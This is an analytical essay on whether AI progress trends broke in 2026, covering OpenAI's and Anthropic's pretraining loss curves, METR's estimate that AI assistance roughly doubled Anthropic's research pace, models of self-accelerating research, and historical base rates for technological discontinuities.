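The slowdown was real in the sense that OpenAI's loss was almost flat for nearly three years, and someone who extended that trend would have forecast very little improvement from pretraining. But a scaling law relates loss to compute, so it gives no reason to expect loss to fall at a company that is not increasing compute.

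### OpenAI's record of 13 models

Pachocki published the record in November 2026 to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. It covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its codebase, and had kept that text out of training.

Loss changed little up to GPT-5.2, except for a lower value in GPT-4.5. It began to improve with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 had a far lower loss, and an unreleased OpenAI model had a lower one still. Some of the early progress in 2026 therefore only brought loss back to the level OpenAI had reached a year before. A chart of only record-setting models would show nothing new between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, and the steep decline would start later.

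Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to all the models except the internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend, in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

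The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR has since given a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. Only a handful of models came out after the breakpoint, and the nearly flat stretch before it makes any later progress look large. If a company's loss had been falling at 0.05 a year, reaching 0.156 would be only a threefold speedup. Still, even the low end of METR's range is a much larger speedup than the ECI's in 2024, which was roughly twofold.

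### Why more compute would not be enough

If a company's pretraining compute grows fourfold a year from $10^{25}$ operations and its loss follows DeepMind's law, loss falls by 0.030 in the first year, 0.024 in the second and 0.019 in the third. The decline slows even though compute grows at a steady rate, so a forecaster relying on the law alone would expect a slowdown, the opposite of the bend in OpenAI's record.

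Faster growth in compute could produce the observed bend, but only if the growth were enormous. Near any given point on the curve, the fall in loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the increase in compute. To make loss fall 7.1 times as fast, a company that had been raising its compute fourfold a year would have to raise it about 19,000-fold a year. A company that had only been doubling its compute each year would have to raise it about 140-fold a year.

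GPT-4.5 provides a second check. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote at its release that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number stood for about ten times as much pretraining compute. If so, using ten times GPT-4's compute lowered the loss by about 0.027. With DeepMind's exponent, that was 30% of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the floor, the lowest loss the same recipe could reach with unlimited compute. The whole gap was therefore about 0.09, less than the 0.117 that METR's line drops in nine months. The calculation is rough because the exponent for OpenAI's code may differ and GPT-4.5 may have used its compute inefficiently. But unless the measurements are misleading, OpenAI must have changed its recipe as well as its budget.

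Steady improvement in training recipes isn't enough to explain a bend either. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months since 2012. These gains make loss fall faster than added compute alone would, but the old slope already included them. For the slope to change, recipes must have improved unusually fast, or many improvements must have arrived together.

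gw argues that they arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model with the codename Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI also had spare compute by then, and that the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 leave enough time for another large run, which by outside estimates takes three or four months. On this account, ordinary research by people continued throughout the flat period, and it reached the models only when OpenAI solved its problems with large runs.

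METR's line falls by about 0.18 between GPT-4's release and November 2026, or 0.05 a year. If gw is right, that average describes OpenAI's underlying progress better than either slope, and the steep stretch will end. The further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model is some evidence that the steep stretch had not ended by November, though one more model could belong to the same backlog. AI's help with research could also have made recipes improve faster, and both explanations could be true.

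### Better data or better models

An improved recipe can mean better training text or a better model and training method. Which of these changed affects how well the new loss figures reflect general ability. If OpenAI had simply put more code into the training text, its models would predict code better but might not improve much at anything else. Raschka names the share of code in the training mix as one likely source of gains.

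Better data can have large effects. In DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, teams competed to select the best training text for a fixed model and training method. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting collection performed about as well on a broad set of language tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train. But selecting text this way can raise test scores without lowering the loss on ordinary web pages, because the model has seen less text like them.

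OpenAI has published results only for code, and it would have to publish loss on several kinds of text to distinguish the two explanations. A larger share of code in the training data should lower the loss on code much more than the loss on other text, such as news articles or novels, whereas a better architecture should lower the loss on all of them.

### Doubts about the measurements

Soon after OpenAI published its record, Ord pointed out that recent models have had more training on code, so a test on code may exaggerate how much pretraining has improved. The best answer to this concern comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured their loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text newer than all of the models. Models that did well on one collection generally did well on the others,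 and the main results hardly depended on which collection was used.

This makes it less likely that the focus on code produced the whole break, but does not rule it out. OpenAI used a single dataset, while each of Ivanov's collections combined three, and single datasets agreed less well with one another. Ivanov's models also came from other companies, which may have changed their training text less than OpenAI did.

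Ord was also concerned that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, which doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI acknowledges that it held back only a small amount of text for testing. A small test set matters less here than it would in an opinion poll, because every model was tested on the same text. If the set contains unusually predictable code, all the losses come out too low, but the differences between models change much less. Still, a few files could have a large influence. If the newer models' training data happened to cover a programming library that those files use, their loss would drop for a reason that has little to do with general progress.

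OpenAI's chart may also not correct for the company's switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the effect could be large. Suppose a passage takes 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 longer tokens and the model predicts the passage exactly as well as before, its average loss rises to 1.00. That difference of 0.10 is almost four times as large as GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o.

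The known tokenizer switch happened in 2024, however, so it cannot explain a break in 2026. It could have hidden an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, loss before 2026 was falling faster than METR's figure of 0.022 a year, and the later speed-up was less than sevenfold. A second switch in 2026, to shorter tokens, could in principle create a false break. OpenAI could rule this out by reporting loss per character of text.

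These problems could get worse if companies adopt limits based on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could have infinite perplexity because it never produced the letter Z. Subtler changes, such as an unusual tokenizer or training for something other than predicting the next token, might be hard to distinguish from honest engineering. Such tricks would make models look weaker than they are. They are unlikely to explain a fast fall in loss that predates any limit, but under a limit, measured loss could level off while pretraining continued to improve.

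None of these doubts makes the 2026 break look spurious, but together they make the sevenfold figure uncertain. They are also a reason to look for the same pattern in results from a company that uses different text and a different tokenizer.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Anthropic tests on its own data, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. The lowest loss is from an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally.

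Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading of the curve, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

That pattern supports part of gw's account. If pretraining had hit a general limit in 2024, Anthropic's pretraining loss should have levelled off too. It did not, so OpenAI's flat years probably had internal causes, and some of the steep fall in its loss in 2026 was catching up. But catching up at OpenAI cannot explain a speed-up at Anthropic. If Anthropic's smaller bend is real, something else made pretraining improve faster at both companies. The evidence for that common change is much weaker than for OpenAI's own break, because it rests on a faint bend in one series.

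Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better methods. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, well below what outsiders had assumed. Improvements in algorithms had outpaced growth in compute. If outside estimates of compute are too high, analysts who compare loss or capability with those estimates have been crediting compute with gains that came from better methods.

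Kaplan also emphasizes reinforcement learning, which brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic was arguing against a limit based on loss alone, so it had a reason to choose examples in which loss fails to reflect much of the gain in capability. But the pattern is even stronger in models from OpenAI, the company that was proposing the limit.

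### A break in one measure and not in another

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest case of capability rising without a fall in loss. ECI growth sped up in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed the same, so anyone tracking only loss would have missed the break. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the ECI, so judging by loss alone would have wrongly ranked it above o3.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. METR found no break at the corresponding time in the ECI or in its own combined measure, the METR Capability Index. This is puzzling because a lower loss should make a model at least somewhat more capable. As a rough guide, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 brought ten index points for a fall in loss of 0.027, or about 370 points per unit of loss. At that rate, nine months on METR's steeper line would add 43 points. Epoch AI has estimated that the ECI frontier grows by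 14 points a year, or 16.6 in the estimate that Ivanov cites, and the frontier has not made a jump close to 43 points.

The conversion rate may be wrong. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and probably also benefited from better post-training, in which case the lower loss accounts for fewer than ten points. Or the fall in loss may be partly specific to code. If most of the improvement was on text like OpenAI's own, a bend of this size could be much too small to see in a general index.

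If METR is right that models also differ in how well they use additional output, OpenAI's models would first have become much better at long reasoning while their loss stayed flat. Their loss would then have fallen while their use of long reasoning improved more slowly. The index doesn't limit how much models write, so it would reflect the sum of both kinds of progress and could keep rising at a steady rate. This is plausible if OpenAI moved staff and compute from one to the other. But for the rate to stay steady, one kind of progress must have slowed by about as much as the other sped up. METR offered this explanation only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports.

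Ivanov's work gives a direct estimate of how fast capability rises when loss does not change. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov corrected their losses for differences between tokenizers and then predicted each model's ECI score from two things, the loss of its pretrained version and its release date:

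$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{date}$$

The coefficient $c$, the yearly gain for models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

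Newer models usually have lower losses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's age from that of its loss. The wide range of sizes helps, because a small model from 2026 can have the same loss as a much larger one from 2025. But developers often train small models on answers written by larger models, which may raise the small models' scores without lowering their loss. The most capable models have no better model to copy, so their progress at fixed loss could be slower than Ivanov's figure.

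With OpenAI's early reasoning models, however, scores rose by 22 points at nearly constant loss between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. That is 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's rate. Ivanov's sample begins after the switch to reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with them. Together, the two results suggest that progress at fixed loss can be very fast when a new training method arrives and then slows. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into post-training. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher.

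## The speed-up since late 2025 and AI's part in it

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. It judged that most of the current speed-up came from AI helping with the research. New training methods probably drove much of the 2024 speed-up, and the gains from a method can run out. A speed-up caused by AI could behave differently, because each better model might speed up work on the next one.

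### How better models could speed up their successors

Suppose each step up in capability makes research $g$ times as fast, while each new step takes $h$ times as much research as the last because the easy ideas are gone. If the first step takes $T$ months, step number $n$ takes

$$T\left(\frac{h}{g}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table shows how many months each step takes when the first takes six.

| $g$ | $h$ | 1st step | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
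|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 10.4 |

When $g$ is larger than $h$, each step comes sooner than the last and the process sustains itself. The slope then depends on how capable models already are, so the trend curves upward without a breakpoint. Taken literally, the first row implies infinitely many steps within 30 months, so some limit outside the formula, such as the time a training run takes, would have to slow the process. When $h$ is larger, better models still help, but progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

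Scarce compute can turn the first row into the second. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a common way to model this is

$$\text{research speed} = L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, from people and AI together, and $K$ is the compute available for experiments. The exponents are from a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses. If AI makes researchers 1.5 times as productive and $K$ stays the same, research goes only 1.25 times as fast. Labour has bottlenecks of its own, too. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher gets at most twice as much done, however much code the AI writes.

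Normally, companies offset the rising difficulty by hiring and buying chips. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. If AI made researchers five times as productive and then never improved on that, progress would be fast for a while and then gradually return to its old rate. In the long run, this would be a level shift rather than a lasting change in slope.

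Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, calculated how large the boost to labour must be if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Some progress comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers do not speed up. If better software normally provides half to two thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. In Cotra's model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to increase by the square of this factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra estimates a boost of perhaps 10 times after allowing for the easy ideas already used up.

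Anthropic staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is little guide to the size of the boost in 2026, but it is a reason not to treat the staff's figure as a measurement.

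### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

The first widely noticed sign of a speed-up was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it scored roughly 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

Anthropic's system card for the model shows how much the apparent change in slope depends on the breakpoint. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) with one at Opus 4.6. There is so little data after the later breakpoint that Mythos Preview largely determines the slope. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

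Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the jump and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It kept the details of the advance secret.

A larger training run is another possible cause. Todd considers it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, along with a fluke or catch-up, better general skills as an agent, and a feedback loop. Mythos Preview's price was about five times as high, which suggests a much larger model. If size explains the jump, the jump should be a level shift, and later models of the same size should improve at the old rate.

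Evidence published since then makes an extraordinary run less likely. Greenblatt had guessed that training took around $10^{27}$ operations. But Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Mythos could be an exception, but METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. To reconcile this with the jump, dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the company's usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it, which would have made Mythos look more exceptional than it was.

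Smaller models also caught up quickly. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 157.7 in late May 2026 and Claude Fable 5, released 12 days later, a score of 162.5. By late July, Opus 5 had reached 161.6. Size alone would not explain how the cheaper Opus family closed most of the gap in two months. Anthropic may have found better methods, or it may have trained the Opus models on output from Mythos. dprkay thinks the training on Mythos output is likely, and it would be another one-time gain.

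In an optional Slack poll, Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The 130 people who responded said about four times, on average. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considered a true fourfold boost very unlikely and asked Anthropic to explain what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

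Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagreed about what a fourfold boost would do. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a boost about ten times larger, or around 40-fold. Greenblatt thought a fourfold boost would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. With the exponents above, and with software providing two thirds of progress, a fivefold boost would double the overall pace. On those assumptions, the 12-fold boost that staff reported later in the year would almost triple the pace, but by Anthropic's estimate it would less than double it. Even accurate answers to staff surveys therefore cannot establish how much AI has sped up progress.

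### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

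METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Taking all its evidence together, METR put the speed-up at around twofold on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably see a single step at Mythos with no change in slope, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimate from roughly 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. However, dprkay noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and took each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model,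 so some of these points may not be independent.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is correct, 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the second is correct, Anthropic's models are stronger than their scores suggest, and 1.9 could still be right. METR's overall judgement of around 2 therefore relies on more than the published benchmark analysis.

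Much of that other evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what was missing. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

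Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

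Outside experts had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up as of autumn 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since people could have produced the jump in April and AI could still have become the main cause by October.

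Readers cannot check the 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. The public evidence includes some hints of other causes. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 employees METR quoted mentioned hiring. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. Another employee favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Tadepalli's objection concerns experiment compute, which is the compute used to test ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but experiment compute may still have grown faster. If AI lets researchers produce four times as many good ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to run four times as many experiments. By the formula above, quadrupling labour alone makes research 2.1 times as fast, and quadrupling both labour and experiment compute makes it four times as fast. Labour then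 gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Splitting METR's 80% the same way leaves 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

The exact split assumes that Anthropic can expand its experiments without paying more for each one. Chips are scarce, so a company that wants more of them for research may have to take them from training or from paying customers. In that case, Anthropic would have expanded compute by less than the model implies, and AI's share would be higher.

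The two shares are also useful for different questions. If Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had produced more ideas to test, removing AI would remove both gains, and 80% would be a fair figure for AI's effect. But Tadepalli's split would still matter for forecasts, because the next speed-up would need even more compute. A company can move chips from other uses to research only until it runs short elsewhere. After that, its research compute can grow only as fast as its total supply.

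Epoch AI expects the global supply of AI chips to become a constraint. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole because they started with a modest share of it. Within a few years, they may hold so much of the world's compute that their growth depends on total chip production. Annual investment is already approaching $1 trillion, so speeding up production further would take dramatic economic changes. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a shortage could still come later.

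The cost of running the AI could become a limit sooner. dprkay read from an OpenAI chart that the OpenAI researchers who used models most were spending $7,500 a day on them by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, spending could double only a few more times before it became hard to sustain.

### A second break or a late first one

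nostalgebraist doubts that the speed-up at Anthropic needs a new cause at all. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and then seemed to improve along a new straight line. Nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's break, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's break should not simply be large-scale RL on reasoning, arriving a year later.

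nostalgebraist saw no sign that the industry's frontier was rising four times as fast as before 2024, as it should be if the industry had doubled its pace twice. Instead, Anthropic's steeper line overtook OpenAI's and became the frontier. Todd describes a similar effect in the companies' revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Growth in the leading companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic made up more of the total.

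METR and nostalgebraist both suspect that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but they disagree about why progress has stayed fast since. Cotra takes METR to be saying that AI is probably the large majority of the reason. However, the faster growth that began with OpenAI's reasoning models in 2024 also lasted well over a year, so a lasting speed-up is not in itself evidence of AI's help. The redacted evidence may include much better reasons for METR's view.

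The timing fits poorly with nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 7.5 points more than Anthropic's model from four months earlier, but the company's best score then rose at only about 9 points a year for seven months before the steeper slope began. If that slope was a late first break, Anthropic had reasoning models for over half a year before it expanded RL enough to change the trend. This is possible, but Anthropic's chief executive wrote in January 2025 that companies were rushing to spend more on RL.

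New scores from November 2026 are a better test. On 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives about 168 for early November, which puts the new record 6 points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it. Those 13 models scattered around the line by only about 1 point, so the gap is hard to dismiss as noise, even though recent scores have margins of error of about 3 points.

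The table shows how fast each company's best score rose between selected releases, in ECI points a year.

| Company | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 (Feb 2024 to Sep 2025) | 22 (Sep 2025 to Jun 2026) | about 27 (Jun to Nov 2026) |
| OpenAI | 15 (Sep 2024 to Aug 2025) | 17 (Aug 2025 to Apr 2026) | about 22 (Apr to Nov 2026) |

The first two periods at both Anthropic and OpenAI match nostalgebraist's description well, but the third does not. OpenAI had already had its reasoning break, so the late arrival of reasoning at Anthropic does not explain why OpenAI sped up again in 2026. The frontier has risen by about 27 points a year since June, more than three times the 8.3 that Epoch AI estimated for the period before April 2024. The argument started from the absence of a fourfold increase, which the frontier is now approaching.

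The third period is short, however, and each of the two scores could be off by 3 points, so Anthropic's rate could easily be wrong by 10 points a year. OpenAI also had another reason to speed up. Its pretraining loss began to fall steeply in 2026, which gw attributes to two years of delayed research arriving at once. The November records are therefore good evidence that the frontier has sped up again, but weaker evidence that AI research assistance is the cause.

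Anthropic's own records could do more to separate the two explanations. If its RL compute rose sharply in late 2025 and capability rose with it, that would support nostalgebraist's explanation. METR saw data on RL and training compute, but its most informative evidence is largely redacted. A more direct test would be for Anthropic to randomly assign similar research projects to teams with its latest models and teams with models from a year earlier, then compare how much each team improved a training method per month. Giving the teams equal access to compute would also address Tadepalli's objection.

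Progress at other companies is a weaker test of the late-arrival account, which predicts that each company will speed up when it expands RL, whether or not its models are good enough to do research. Alibaba's best ECI score rose from 147.2 in February 2026 to 156.4 in August, a rate of 20 points a year, after growing slowly over the previous half-year. But Alibaba's staff can use public coding agents, and the company may train its models on the output of stronger models, so this speed-up fits several explanations.

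Anthropic's future trend will also help distinguish between these explanations. One late expansion of RL should produce one bend and then a straight line, while growing help from AI could keep making the line steeper. A straight line would not rule out AI's help, because rising difficulty could cancel the extra acceleration. Further steepening would be more informative, and Anthropic may already have some evidence of it. Charts that Kaplan published in December include three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2. Outsiders can't tell whether this reflects further acceleration or another step up in size without knowing how much compute went into that model.

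## Whether breaks can be anticipated

Someone can expect a trend to break eventually without knowing the cause. Predicting whether growth will speed up or slow down, and why, takes more knowledge, and predicting the date takes still more. Several forecasters in 2024 and 2025 named a cause correctly but usually missed the date or the size of the change.

### How often trends have broken

The longest record in AI covers training compute, not capability. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimates the compute used to train 123 notable systems since 1952. Compute doubled every 21.3 months until 2010, roughly as fast as chips improved, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. Yearly growth therefore rose from about 1.5-fold to 4.3-fold. In late 2015, companies also began to train a few very large models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo, on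 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute for these models doubled every 9.9 months.

Slope changes may be more common than the one clear case in 70 years suggests, because the record has only 19 systems from before 2010, too few to show a change that lasted a few years. The record also contains a false alarm. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems and argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest model of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attributed both results to small samples and to fitting one trend to two different groups of models. Compute is also only an input, so capability can speed up while compute grows steadily, as seems to have happened since 2024.

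AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers a much wider range of technologies. It looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures, such as the longest bridge span and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least a century. Some of these jumps were measured against a poorly defined earlier trend. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) counts ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to some measure.

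Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 32% had a clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper bound because it picked cases that looked likely to contain jumps. A separate rough estimate, based on 50 technologies, was closer to 8%.

The bigger difficulty for AI is that the jumps are too small for AI Impacts to have counted, since it looked for jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. The jump that came with reasoning models was worth about nine months on the ECI, and nine months of OpenAI's fast progress on pretraining loss in 2026 was worth a little over five years. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular, won the main contest in 2012. A trend without a ten-year jump can still change enough to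 make a three-year forecast badly wrong.

AI Impacts did not count slope changes, but it noted four of them along the way.

| Measure | Growth before | Growth after | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | Printing press |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | A new ceramic material, 1987 |
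| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | The Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | Jet-propelled cars |

In each case, growth sped up at about the time a new technology arrived. This resembles the 2024 break in AI, when companies adopted a new training method, and suggests that forecasters should watch for new methods more than for irregularities in the curve. The cases include no slowdowns, but that means little because AI Impacts was looking for sudden progress.

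AI's capability record is the most relevant one, but also the shortest. METR's time-horizon data cover about seven years and contain one fairly well-supported speed-up. If breaks arrive at random at a constant rate, one break in seven years implies a 35% chance of another within three years, and two would imply 58%. But with only one event, the 95% interval around the 35% estimate runs from about 1% to 91%. The record is a very poor basis for a precise probability, though it does give good reason not to assume that the slope will last.

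The yearly chance of a breakthrough may also not be constant. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggested a roughly 8% chance per year of a breakthrough big enough to lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two. A critic replied that this seemed low given how many more people now work on AI. If breakthroughs depend on the amount of research done, they become more frequent as the field grows and as AI does more of the research.

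### Why curve fitting gives little warning

A break might still be predictable if the curve began to bend before it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that bend. With a single break, it is

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c}}\left[1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right]^{-kf}$$

Here $y$ is a measure of performance, such as an error rate, and $x$ is whatever the researcher increases, such as training compute or data. The limit that $y$ approaches is $a$, and $b$ sets the height of the curve. Without the part in square brackets, this is an ordinary scaling law with slope $c$ on a chart with two logarithmic axes. The break has a position $d$, a change in slope $k$, and a number $f$ that sets how gradual the bend is. When $x$ is far below $d$, the bracket is close to 1 and has little effect. When $x$ is far above $d$, the slope has changed by $k$. A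 curve with several breaks has one such bracket for each, all multiplied together.

How much warning the data give depends on $f$. The table shows how far the error rate falls below the old law's prediction as $x$ approaches and passes the break, assuming $a$ is zero and the slope steepens by 0.4.

| $x$ compared with the break | Sharp bend ($f=0.1$) | Gradual bend ($f=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | effectively 0 | 3.7% |
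| One half | 0.004% | 15% |
| At the break | 2.7% | 24% |
| Twice | 24% | 36% |

Careful measurements could reveal the gradual bend well in advance. The sharp bend can't be detected even halfway to the break, because the deviation at that point is only 0.004%, and two training runs with the same settings usually differ by far more than that.

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to smaller training runs and predicting larger ones. Theirs gave the best predictions on 69% of 72 image-recognition tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The next best formula was most accurate on 14% and 10%. In most of the tests, however, the data used for fitting already included the region around the break, so the results show that the formula can continue a curve after a break has begun.

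The researchers tested the limit by training small models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only with results from runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging over unlimited training runs, they still needed data from as far as 415. They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

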